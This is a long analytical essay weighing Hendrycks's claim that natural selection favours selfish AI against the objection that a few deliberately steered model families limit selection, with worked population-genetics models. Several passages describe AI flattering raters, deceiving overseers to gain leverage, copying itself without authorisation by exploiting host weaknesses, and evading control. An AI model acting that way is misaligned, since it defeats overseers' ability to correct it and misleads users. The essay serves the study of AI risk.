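# Do a few deliberately managed AI model families leave room for natural selection?

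## The argument that natural selection will shape AI

In Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, living things come to fit their surroundings because individuals differ, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring take after their parents. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will also undergo natural selection, and that it will push them towards traits that harm people. The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, trace it to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Recent versions of the argument use a stricter definition of natural selection than Butler's. One objection to them is that a handful of developers make the most capable AI, each deliberately managing a few model families,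 which may leave little room for natural selection.

### Three conditions for natural selection

The definition comes from *The Units of Selection*, in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from (retention, or heredity in biology), and individuals with different traits survive or multiply at different rates (differential fitness). The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. In a 1985 restatement, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, Lewontin held that the three principles are necessary and sufficient, so any trait that meets them "may be expected to evolve".

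These conditions for natural selection don't include genes, or even life. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring took after their parents through genes or through culture. Individuals also don't have to compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster than the other.

An experiment that Lewontin described shows how little natural selection requires. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single molecule of RNA into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the faulty copies multiplied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, starting from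 equal numbers and with enough building blocks, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 42,000 to one after an hour. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. So whether a trait is an advantage depends on the surroundings, and therefore on who or what sets them.

Web browsers are a clear example of natural selection outside biology. They differ in speed, features and how well they display a page. Each release keeps most of the previous release's code. Users install some browsers and abandon others, and developers copy what users like. Over about twenty years, Microsoft's Internet Explorer went from dominance to retirement, Google's Chrome spread, and Microsoft built its next browser, Edge, on the same underlying code as Chrome. Although engineers deliberately designed each browser, none of them decided what the whole population of browsers would look like.

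A population can meet these minimum conditions more or less fully. For example, most computer viruses copy themselves at different rates but have no source of new variation, so Boudry and Friederich class them as a marginal case of natural selection.

### From the conditions to selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the three conditions to AI. He argued that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential future AIs will tend to be selfish, and human control over them will gradually weaken.

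Hendrycks argues that AI will meet each of the conditions for natural selection, starting with variation. He expects many AI agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions, with little supervision) rather than one all-powerful machine. Different people and organisations want different things from AI, several systems can work in parallel where a single one would be a bottleneck, and specialised systems tend to arrive before general ones. A mixed population is also useful because pooling the answers of several different models usually gives better predictions than relying on one, and it removes the single point of failure.

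The retention condition is even easier to meet. Hendrycks requires only that successive versions correlate to some degree, and it is hard to think of software whose versions don't. A developer can copy a model outright or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of data so that some of its behaviour changes and most of it stays. Even a team that trains a new model from scratch reuses the designs and datasets that worked last time, and AIs can pick up behaviour from other AIs by imitation.

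Finally, differential fitness follows from the fact that people adopt some AIs more than others. Accuracy and low cost help a system spread, but being hard to remove can help too. If two agents do a job equally well, but an operator can switch one off in a minute while a firm's daily work depends so heavily on the other that removing it would stop the business, the second is more likely to be running in five years and to be the one the firm builds on. Seeming useful also helps. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a model that flatters the raters may score above one that corrects them.

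Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that increases one's own propagation at the expense of others, regardless of intention. A cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense even if it means no harm, and an AI could likewise be selfish without wanting anything.

In this argument, competition also gives the people who use AI a reason to supervise it less. Human checking is slow and costs money, so a firm that lets its agents act alone will move faster than a rival that reviews every step. Competition also rewards agents with fewer scruples. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an agent told never to break it can do, and it can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. It will therefore do better where an undetected offence would be advantageous. If people copy the most successful agents, the looser instruction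 spreads.

Nature also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks argues at length that it would not extend to relations between AIs and people. Reciprocity, in which one animal helps another and expects help back, lasts only while each has something to offer, and people may have little to offer a far more capable AI. Kin selection favours helping relatives. In the biologist W. D. Hamilton's standard formula, a gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the two animals, b is the reproductive gain to the one helped, and c is the reproductive loss to the helper. Since r is close to zero between an AI and a human, almost no benefit is large enough. Group selection, in which cooperative groups outcompete quarrelsome ones, would make AIs loyal to groups of AIs.

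These points show that several of the ways kindness evolves in nature are unavailable to AIs, but not that selection among AIs must reward unkindness. That depends on what makes an AI spread. AIs that spread only by pleasing careful customers would be under very different selection pressures from the animals in the comparison. The premise about selfishness is therefore less secure than the claim that some selection will occur.

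### A matter of degree

Hendrycks describes his argument as "a question of degree", whereas other arguments for danger from AI depend on whether some particular fault will appear. Once the three conditions hold, some selection is certain, and the open question is how intense it will be.

The intensity of selection depends on three things. The first is how fast AIs adapt. Selection acts over generations rather than years, and software can go through versions far faster than any animal can breed. The second is how many varied AIs there are, because choosing among near-identical systems changes little. The third is how intense the economic or military competition is. For Lewontin, selection could occur without a struggle over scarce resources, but for Hendrycks, competition strengthens selection by punishing those who keep a weaker design. He expects all three to be high, with new versions eventually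 appearing from one second to the next.

This framing is reasonable, but it shows where the argument is vulnerable. The same work gives car designs and musical genres as examples of things that evolve, and nobody worries about those. The conditions for natural selection are easy to meet, so the argument depends almost entirely on its estimate of how intense the selection is. A critic can accept every earlier step and still answer that adaptation is slow, that the variants are few or that the rivalry is weak.

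### Who does the selecting

Natural selection, defined broadly enough to cover software, is change in a population that occurs because some variants are copied or kept more than others, and variants pass on the traits responsible. In artificial selection, people choose which variants continue, using their own criteria. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Darwin based his idea of natural selection on what animal and plant breeders do on purpose, with nature taking the breeder's place in the wild.

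Both processes can satisfy the three conditions, so meeting them doesn't show which process is at work. Yet the results can differ enormously. Wolves that avoid people and dogs that obey them descend from the same ancestors but adapted to different selection pressures. Boudry and Friederich use domestication as their model for AI. They argue that people can select docile AIs, in which case even ruthless market competition need not produce selfish ones. They grant that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger. Hendrycks gives the distinction little weight because he thinks people's choices mostly serve competition anyway.

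*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), draws a similar distinction. It concerns AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In what the paper calls breeder scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from open environments, and human control erodes. The paper draws on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs and reports that in ecosystem conditions selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Those experiments don't establish how close current AI is to such open competition. Boudry, who accepts the distinction between the two scenarios, argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About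 to Go Feral* (2026) that it is further off than the three suggest.

Having a breeder in charge does not by itself make a breeder scenario safe. Farmers have selected cattle for milk and meat, traits that do not help the animals escape, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it evade their control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the institute of one of the authors, draws this contrast and warns more generally that unless control over reproduction is perfect, selection will most strongly favour whatever escapes that control, as it does when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

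Boudry also raised his doubts in a published comment. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that a breeder of complex AI has to judge it by what it does, as a farmer judges a cow, and so can miss a catastrophic failure that occurs very rarely. They also describe how one scenario could turn into the other. An AI that deceives its overseers gains leverage over them, and may use it to acquire the ability to copy itself with heritable changes. Part of that ability already exists. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Self-copying alone is not evolution, as they acknowledge. The copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and spread unequally because of them.

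Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check for this loop. Their proposed assessment covers whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one instance to the next, whether something alters them, whether rewards or market success select among the results, and whether the system can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots. Regulators can inspect these things, so they would at least have more than competing intuitions to go on.

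### Models, weights and lineages

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which the American developer Anthropic released in November 2026. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and a computer can copy them exactly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that are the same underlying model, so counting variants by brand name would count this model twice. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

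A lineage is a series of models from one developer in which each version inherits data, methods, code or weights from earlier ones. Fable and Mythos have gone from version 5 to 5.1 and then, on November 9, to 5.2. The *System Card* (2026) for 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, is dated September 1. Anthropic also maintains the Claude Opus line, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes that model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8.

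Steering is a developer's deliberate choice of what changes from one version of a lineage to the next. When Anthropic tested Fable 5, it found that some of the model's responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had become worse. The company largely dealt with this by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and began working to correct the fault in the training of future releases. A cattle breeder who notices a bad trait also acts on it in the next generation, but has to wait for a better animal to turn up, whereas a developer can try to train the correction in.

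## The objection from few, steered model families

The concentration objection holds that natural selection cannot dominate AI design because there are too few developers and model families, and developers steer those families. When a developer chooses what changes from one version of a model to the next, natural selection has less influence on the design.

### The objection step by step

The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

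1. Only a few developers can build frontier models.
2. Each of these developers maintains only a few lineages.
3. Developers choose what changes between versions, so the changes are not accidents.
4. Natural selection dominates design only where there are many different variants and many competitors.
5. Therefore, natural selection does not dominate the design of frontier models.

The objection covers only frontier models, although people have published a huge number of smaller ones. The claim it disputes has a similar restriction. Hendrycks's lecture slides say natural selection "will dominate the selection of the most influential AIs", although they later say only that it "may be a dominant force". An objector therefore has to show only that something else does more to shape the most influential AIs, not that no selection occurs. But the most influential models may not be the most capable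 ones. A cheap, widely used model might matter more than a better one that few people can afford.

The argument that small numbers weaken selection also combines two claims: that few variants leave little to choose between, and that a developer with few competitors may face no penalty for keeping a worse design. The number of companies does not show how much variation exists, because one developer could test a thousand versions of a model before releasing any, and a hundred firms could all sell products built on the same model.

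### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the objection is that natural selection hardly operates on frontier models. It relies on there being few developers and lineages, and on the claim that selection needs many. It doesn't rely on steering, because even if three lineages changed at random, selection among them could still be weak, and chance would decide most of what happened, which biologists call drift. Steering only replaces chance with developers' decisions.

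In the weak version of the objection, natural selection operates, but developers' intentions outweigh it. Steering is essential to this version, and the number of model families matters less. Having few developers supports the objection mainly because a firm with few rivals may find it easier to reject a change that would sell.

The weak version also needs the assumption, missing from the list, that developers choose by their own standards. If a firm designs every change to win customers from a rival, and drops any change that fails to, competition has set the direction of its models even though nothing about them is accidental.

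Web browsers are a difficult case for the strong version. Engineers at a few companies chose the changes, yet users still drove Internet Explorer out of the market. Browsers fit the weak version better, because engineers and users both wanted speed, security and new features. But when intentions and selection favour the same things, it is hard to tell which had more influence. The best evidence would come from cases where a developer wants something that loses market share.

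### What Hendrycks asks of his critics

In an appendix to his 2023 paper, Hendrycks considers the strong version of this objection, in which a critic calls natural selection negligible and wants to discuss only artificial selection. He replies that the critic must argue either that natural selection won't occur or that it will be weak. To show that it will be weak, the critic must argue that AIs will adapt slowly and that there will be few different agents and little competition.

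Taken literally, the concentration objection fails Hendrycks's test because it addresses the number of agents and the amount of competition but not speed.

The test is too strict, though. Hendrycks himself cites the geneticist R. A. Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. If so, a severe enough shortage of variation would keep selection weak however quickly new versions appeared, but faster releases could make up for a mild shortage. The objector therefore needs to show how severe the shortage is, and listing a few companies doesn't show that.

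Hendrycks answers the weak version of the objection by claiming that people's choices mostly serve competition anyway. A developer that breeds selfishness out of its agents may lose to a less careful one. Changing an agent after release may also be impractical, just as nobody can now shut down the internet to redesign it for security. He concludes that, on this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

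That conclusion comes partly from the definition. If every choice made under competition counts as natural selection, then so does a car maker's decision to add airbags to attract buyers. Under a definition that broad, natural selection would no longer be much reason to expect selfish products.

Hendrycks grants that artificial selection can be powerful in one situation, when people design a single agent that is free from competitive pressure and not yet part of their lives. He illustrates a similar case with an imaginary laboratory, OpenMind, which discovers a simple algorithm that learns any task at least as well as a human. Its researchers have already thought hard about how to make AI benefit people. They sell the algorithm to governments and companies at a reasonable price, so others have little reason to develop a rival, and OpenMind comes to dominate AI as Google has dominated search.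 The researchers' intentions then shape most or all human-level AI agents.

Hendrycks calls this scenario highly improbable. It is the extreme case of the concentration objection, with one developer, one design and no serious competitor. The objection does not need the scenario's further assumption that the researchers are all trustworthy and that power does not corrupt them. If the researchers were malicious, their intentions would still decide what AI was like, and natural selection would still have little to do with it. The objection is about what shapes AI, so it could be correct even if AI turned out badly.

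Several developers are building frontier AI, which puts the real situation somewhere between OpenMind and the open competition Hendrycks expects. The objection implies that a handful of firms behave more like one firm than like an ecosystem. Hendrycks gives reasons to doubt this, chiefly that different users want different things and will adapt agents to suit themselves. His OpenMind story leaves out this adaptation, though governments and companies that bought the algorithm could presumably give it very different goals.

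### Why full-scale variants are scarce

Part of the case for small numbers comes from the cost of training. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), addresses a different worry, that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of safety methods (the "sharp left turn"). People who expect this leap often point to the rapid rise of humans. Pope argues that the comparison fails because effort is distributed so differently in evolution and in AI development.

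Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn dies with them. Only differences in reproduction carry over to the next generation, and they change the species slightly. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Humans partly overcame this loss when culture let them pass on what they had learned, and their abilities then grew very quickly.

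Pope writes that the best known way to use a given amount of computing power is to train one big model. Splitting it across millions of tiny models with slightly different designs would produce much less capability, so AI developers don't work that way. They can use small models to tune the training process before the large run. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, predicting some aspects of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final run.

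This supports the premise that few full-scale variants exist, but small trial models are variants too, and developers can train many of them. A hundred trials, each using a thousandth of the final run's computing power, would together use a tenth of it. If developers use the settings that do best in the trials for the large model, some selection has taken place before that model exists. Because the developer sets the criteria, this selection counts against the strong version more than the weak one.

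*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) gives another reason to think variation is scarce. It describes many AI models as monolithic entities that cannot generate variation by themselves. Even a population of models becomes more alike if all of them learn to minimise the same error on the same data, so adding more models would not guarantee much more variety. However, the paper is about how to add mutation to machine learning, and its point is about unplanned variation. Lewontin's conditions do not require differences to arise in any particular way, so models still vary if two developers deliberately give them different personalities.

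### What selection acts on

Counting models makes sense only if selection acts on whole models. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that selection in machine learning mostly acts on parameters (the weights), architectures, training procedures and datasets. Developers keep the ones that do well on the tasks they care about. Self-preservation is basic to animals because every living organism descends from an unbroken chain of ancestors that reproduced, but no part of the machine learning process aims at keeping any individual system in existence.

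Drexler points out other differences. A failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, but an intermediate state of a model in training can be useless and still contain information that leads to a better one. Developers can also adopt each other's inventions at once, whereas bats cannot inherit the wings of birds. Many AI products now combine dozens of models that run briefly for one task, so it is unclear which of them would be the individual that survives.

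Drexler's account is more convincing about training than about what happens afterwards. He says that systems get deployed according to how well they serve people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates the two stages. It likens gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, to the growth of a single organism. Developers, consumers and regulators then influence which models people use, copy or ban, much as an environment influences which organisms survive and reproduce. On this view, selection does act on whole models.

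Selection can also favor persistence in models that nobody trains to persist, just as it did in bacteria without anyone setting survival as a goal. A trait spreads whenever it causes its bearers to last longer or leave more copies. If users become attached to a model and protest when its developer tries to retire it, the traits that made them attached may last longer too. But one protest is a single event, and a complex drive for self-preservation would probably take many rounds of selection among many variants to develop this way. The concentration objection could strengthen Drexler's argument on this point.

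The forum post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats training itself as breeding, on the grounds that people choose the text a model learns from and design the situations in which it earns rewards. A breeder likewise shapes the animals' environment. If every adjustment in training counts as a small act of selection, there is plenty of selection even with one developer and one model. This would refute the strong version of the objection in name only, because the developer would have written the criteria for every step.

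*Darwin's LLMs*, another forum post, takes the opposite side and argues that discussions of AI risk fixate on what "a handful of powerful actors" decide, when natural selection acts regardless of their intentions. It borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of a replicator, which is anything that gets copied, including a digital file or an idea. A training trick or a way of phrasing answers is a replicator in this sense, and it can spread between companies even if the number of companies never changes. A count of lineages could therefore miss much of what is being copied. But the argument still needs evidence that the things that spread this way make AI more selfish, and showing that they are easy to copy doesn't establish that.

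Drexler thinks the pressures on AI push it towards pleasing people, as similar pressures did with domestic animals, but he doesn't find this reassuring. Social media companies optimised their systems for engagement, and he blames those systems for addiction and polarisation, even though they did what their designers selected them to do. He also warns in a footnote that economic pressure on companies and their AI could produce self-preserving behaviour. He is describing what happens by default, and he allows for exceptions.

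### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument comes closest to the weak version of the objection. They write that the usual test of domestication in biology is whether people control reproduction. House cats only partly pass, since most roam freely and choose their own mates. Current AI passes easily, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and leave behind slightly altered copies, one of which became GPT-5. Even when people use genetic algorithms, which find solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates, they decide when to start and stop them.

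Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many of them gentle, often by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. They say he uses the minimal definition to show that AI will undergo natural selection, then predicts selfishness, which typically results from blind selection, where nobody with foresight chooses what reproduces.

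They also distinguish between directing variation and guiding selection, and consider guiding selection more consequential. Even if changes arose at random, an intelligent selector could keep the docile variants and discard the rest. The concentration objection as it stands is weak on this point, because its premise about steering covers only variation. If developers choose the changes, it is still an open question who decides which of the changed models succeed.

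In a competitive market, customers make much of that decision. Boudry and Friederich answer that customers can select for safety. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly through regulation and partly because passengers care about crashes. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar point in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He observes that people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 because it pleased them more, and that most employers don't look for ruthless assistants. He faults Hendrycks for not building these choices into a formal model.

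The airline comparison is limited because customers can select only for what they notice. Passengers find out when a plane crashes, but someone who gets a confident, flattering and wrong answer from an AI may never know it was wrong. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is more opaque than an aircraft and has a far wider range of uses, which makes it harder to regulate. They reply that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genes. They also mention that breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, so selection by people can go wrong even when it isn't blind.

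Deception is a harder problem for Boudry and Friederich, because an AI that understood how people were selecting it could hide its selfishness and still be selected. They accept this, but note that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry goes further and says that a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. That seems too strong, because deception does affect what gets passed on if misleading answers win good ratings and the developer uses those ratings to train the next version.

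Human control over reproduction may also be temporary. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to AIs that design their successors, assumes only that humans will control reproduction at first, by deciding which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. The paper also notes that an advanced AI might design a descendant that has little in common with it. The AI would be making that change deliberately, without a human choosing it, so the premise that humans steer the lineages would no longer hold, even if there were still only a few.

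None of these writers states the concentration objection in full. It combines Hendrycks's list of what a critic must show with points that Pope, Drexler, and Boudry and Friederich made for other purposes. Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on who does the selecting, so it would apply equally if there were a hundred developers. In a plain-language summary of the argument, Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini provide variation and that the market eliminates unsuccessful AIs. His 2026 exchange with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry is also about whether AI could escape human control over its copying, not how many companies make it.

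Domestication could therefore continue even if the concentration objection fails. But it could also break down in a world with only one developer and one model, because that model would have gone feral if it began copying itself without permission.

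## How much selection a small population allows

The fourth premise of the concentration objection is that natural selection dominates only where there are many variants and many competitors, but "many" is undefined. Hendrycks's claim that selection will be intense is just as vague. In a Marginal Revolution post about Hendrycks headed "Model this!", Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks would leap to such extreme conclusions without one. He wanted a model to include both people's preference for AIs that please them and the incentives people can give AIs through contracts, as employers do with staff.

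This section starts with three standard models from population genetics. They cover how often chance outweighs a real advantage, how much a breeder gains by choosing among only a few candidates, and how selection combines with steering.

### Luck in a small population

The Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, is a simple model of drift. A population has a fixed number of individuals, N. At each step one individual makes a copy of itself, with fitter individuals more likely to do so, and the copy replaces an individual picked at random. Eventually every individual descends from the same ancestor. Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2019), in *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating*, give the probability that a single new variant takes over the population:

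(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

Here r is the variant's fitness relative to the rest of the population, so r = 1.1 means it reproduces 10 per cent faster. A variant with no advantage takes over with probability 1/N.

In a population of 1,000, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage takes over about 9.1 per cent of the time, 91 times as often as a variant with no advantage, which takes over 0.1 per cent of the time. In a population of five, the two probabilities are 24 per cent and 20 per cent, so the advantage hardly matters. Even a variant that reproduces 10 per cent more slowly than the rest takes over a population of five 16 per cent of the time, but it has practically no chance in a population of 1,000.

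As a rule of thumb, in a population of N individuals, luck outweighs any reproductive advantage smaller than about 1/N. That threshold is 20 per cent for five individuals and 0.1 per cent for 1,000. Population size matters less for larger advantages. A variant that reproduces twice as fast as the others has about a 50 per cent chance of taking over in either population.

This is the best mathematical support for the strong version of the objection. If five developers each have their own way of training models, and one way is slightly better for business, that way may well lose.

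But the result depends on what N counts. If it counts users' subscriptions rather than developers, N is in the millions, even if there are only five products. Suppose a variant with a 10 per cent advantage starts with a fifth of the population. If that is one individual out of five, the variant has a 24 per cent chance of taking over, as before, but if it is 200 out of 1,000, the chance of failing is only about five in a billion. Web browsers come in only a few kinds, but people have installed them on so many computers that drift can't explain how Chrome beat Internet Explorer.

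Drift can be weak even when there are few variants, because its strength depends on how many independent decisions settle the outcome. It is strong when a handful of research directors each choose a training method, and weak when millions of people choose for themselves. It becomes stronger if those people all follow the same ranking or if one manager chooses for a whole company.

Who copies whom also matters. If a large population has one central member that exchanges copies with all the others, a variant with fitness r spreads as if its fitness were r². A 10 per cent advantage then succeeds about 17 per cent of the time instead of 9. Developers who all imitate one leader might resemble this arrangement. However, the central member gives no such boost in a version of the process studied by Tkadlec and colleagues, in which an individual dies first and its neighbours compete to fill the gap.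 That version is more like customers replacing a product they have dropped.

The Moran process leaves out foresight. Developers can see that a competitor has a better method and adopt it, but the individuals in the model can't. The model also keeps the population constant, so no new company enters and none grows to ten times the size of its rivals. Both omissions make the model poor at predicting what will happen to any one company, and the first probably makes it exaggerate the role of luck.

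### Choosing the best of a few

Drift matters when selection is unreliable. Suppose instead that a breeder can compare all the candidates and always keep the best. How much worse off is the breeder with five candidates than with 1,000?

If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best candidate's advantage over the average depends on the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average. The table shows the typical advantage. The last column applies the breeder's equation, explained below, assuming that the standard deviation is 10 points and that half of the advantage carries over to the next generation.

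| Candidates | Lead of the best, in standard deviations | Gain in the next generation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 |

A breeder choosing from 1,000 candidates gains only 2.8 times as much as a breeder choosing from five, despite having 200 times as many candidates. Very high scores are so rare that each further improvement requires many more candidates than the last.

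The breeder's equation is R = h²S. The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. Heritability, h², is the fraction of that lead that their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the average. If the best of five cows gives 11.6 litres more than average and heritability is 0.5, her line gains 5.8 litres, assuming the bull is equally good.

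For AI, heritability depends on what counts as offspring. An exact copy of a model's weights inherits all of the model's features, but a developer that trains the next version from scratch may carry over only some of them. Part of a winning score may also be luck, for example because the test questions happened to suit that candidate, and this part won't recur.

Repeated selection can more than make up for having few candidates. In this example, ten rounds of choosing the best of five would gain 58 points using 50 candidates in all, while a single round with 1,000 candidates would gain 16. The comparison assumes that each generation is as varied as the last, which requires a steady supply of new differences.

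Similarity between candidates is a more serious limit than their number. Halving the standard deviation halves the gain, and a breeder with 1,000 candidates would lose about as much by discarding all but 12 of them. The concentration objection would therefore be stronger if it relied more on how alike the model families are and less on how few there are.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, found similar diminishing returns in a model with only two lineages. The environment suddenly changes, and the behaviour that now works best belongs to a lineage that makes up one in 10,000 of the population. They measured how many generations the population needs to recover 99 per cent of the growth it loses by keeping its old behaviour.

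Recovery takes about 145 generations if behaviour is fixed and the better lineage has to outgrow the other. It takes 22 if members of the larger lineage can learn, closing a tenth of the gap in each generation and passing on what they have learned. If they also generate modified versions of themselves and keep the best before learning, recovery takes 6.2 generations with one modified version per generation, 4.1 with five, and 3.9 with ten.

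So a population with two lineages can change very quickly, mostly because one lineage improves itself rather than because the other replaces it. As the two become more alike, natural selection between them weakens. This fits the view that developers' deliberate changes matter more than selection among their products, but those changes aren't necessarily good. When Lo and Zhao made the evaluator reward the wrong behaviour, generating more versions only made the lineage reach that behaviour sooner. Natural selection helped in that case, because the lineage with the right behaviour slowly outgrew the other.

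Their model's assumptions favor self-improvement, since every modified version moves at least slightly towards the target and the evaluator always identifies the best. The bell-curve calculation also makes a favorable assumption, that candidates are independent. Candidates from one developer may share training data and therefore faults, and choosing among them cannot remove a fault they all have.

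The best-of-n figures count against the strong version of the objection, because even five candidates allow considerable selection. They don't affect the weak version, because the calculation is the same whether a developer picks the winner by its own standards or the market does.

### Selection and steering in one equation

The geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the two influences. It gives the change in the average of any trait, z, from one generation to the next:

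change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

In this equation, w is a lineage's growth factor and w̄ is the average growth factor. The first term is the selection term, and its covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when lineages with more of the trait z grow faster. The second, the transmission term, averages the change in the trait between parent and offspring, Δz, giving more weight to lineages that grow more. In biology the transmission term mostly contains mutation, while for AI it contains steering.

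Three hypothetical model lineages are equally common but differ in how much they flatter users. On a scale from 0 to 1 they score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, an average of 0.40. Users like flattery, so the lineages' growth factors are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The table shows the average score after one generation under three kinds of steering.

| What developers do | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
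|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | +0.027 | 0 | 0.427 |
| Each reduce flattery by 0.1 | +0.027 | −0.100 | 0.327 |
| Each move halfway towards the fastest grower | +0.027 | +0.087 | 0.513 |

The lineages, their number and the users' tastes are the same in every row. In the second row, the developers follow their own standards and reduce flattery by far more than the 0.027 needed to hold the average steady against selection. In the third row, they copy what succeeds, and their steering raises flattery more than three times as much as selection does. This difference is why the weak version of the objection depends on developers choosing by their own standards.

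The number of lineages doesn't appear in the equation, so 300 lineages, with 100 at each of the three scores, would give the same results. The results depend on how much the lineages differ and how closely those differences are tied to growth.

Copying the fastest-growing lineage also hides the influence of competition. After one round of copying, the three lineages score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If users' tastes stay the same, the selection term falls from 0.027 to about 0.006 in the next round. Someone who started observing then would see three similar lineages, very little selection between them and developers in charge of every change. They would not see that the developers had increased flattery because it had won customers.

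Fisher's theorem, which Hendrycks uses to link variation to the speed of adaptation, is a special case of Price's equation. If the trait is growth itself and offspring grow exactly as fast as their parents, average growth rises by the variance in growth (the square of the standard deviation) divided by average growth. In the example, the average growth factor would rise from 1 to 1.027. If all three lineages grew equally fast, the average wouldn't rise.

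The condition about offspring is hard to meet when each version differs greatly from the last. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* shows that without it, average fitness need not rise and can fall to zero, for example when every program in a single line designs a less successful successor. The paper also proves that average fitness approaches the highest level any descendant can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that only ever copies itself. This holds even if the population starts from a single program, so a single origin doesn't prevent selection once the descendants differ.

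Price's equation only sorts the changes that occur. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes this sorting as accounting rather than a separate law of evolution. The equation can't predict next year's growth factors or explain why a lineage grew. If the most flattering model grew because its developer had the best sales team, the equation would still count the resulting rise in flattery as selection.

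Such coincidences are common when there are few lineages. If growth were unrelated to flattery, ranking three lineages by flattery would still put their growth rates in perfect rising or falling order one time in three. For ten lineages, the chance is about one in 1.8 million. This is again an effect of drift, and it limits what anyone can learn from watching a few companies compete.

Steering may itself involve selection. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) extends Price's equation to organisations made up of people and AIs, and separates selection between organisations from selection among the people and among the AIs inside each one. The number of developers bears only on selection between organisations. If a developer produces several candidate models and releases one, an equation written for whole companies would include the effect of that choice in the transmission term, along with everything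 else the developer did.

### Adding people's choices

Lo and Zhao's second model, published in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), includes something close to Cowen's first request. In the model, an AI either uses some of its resources to do something useful for people or uses all of them to copy itself. Occasionally a failure hits all the AIs in a lineage at once, because they share weights and infrastructure. People then decide which ones to restore.

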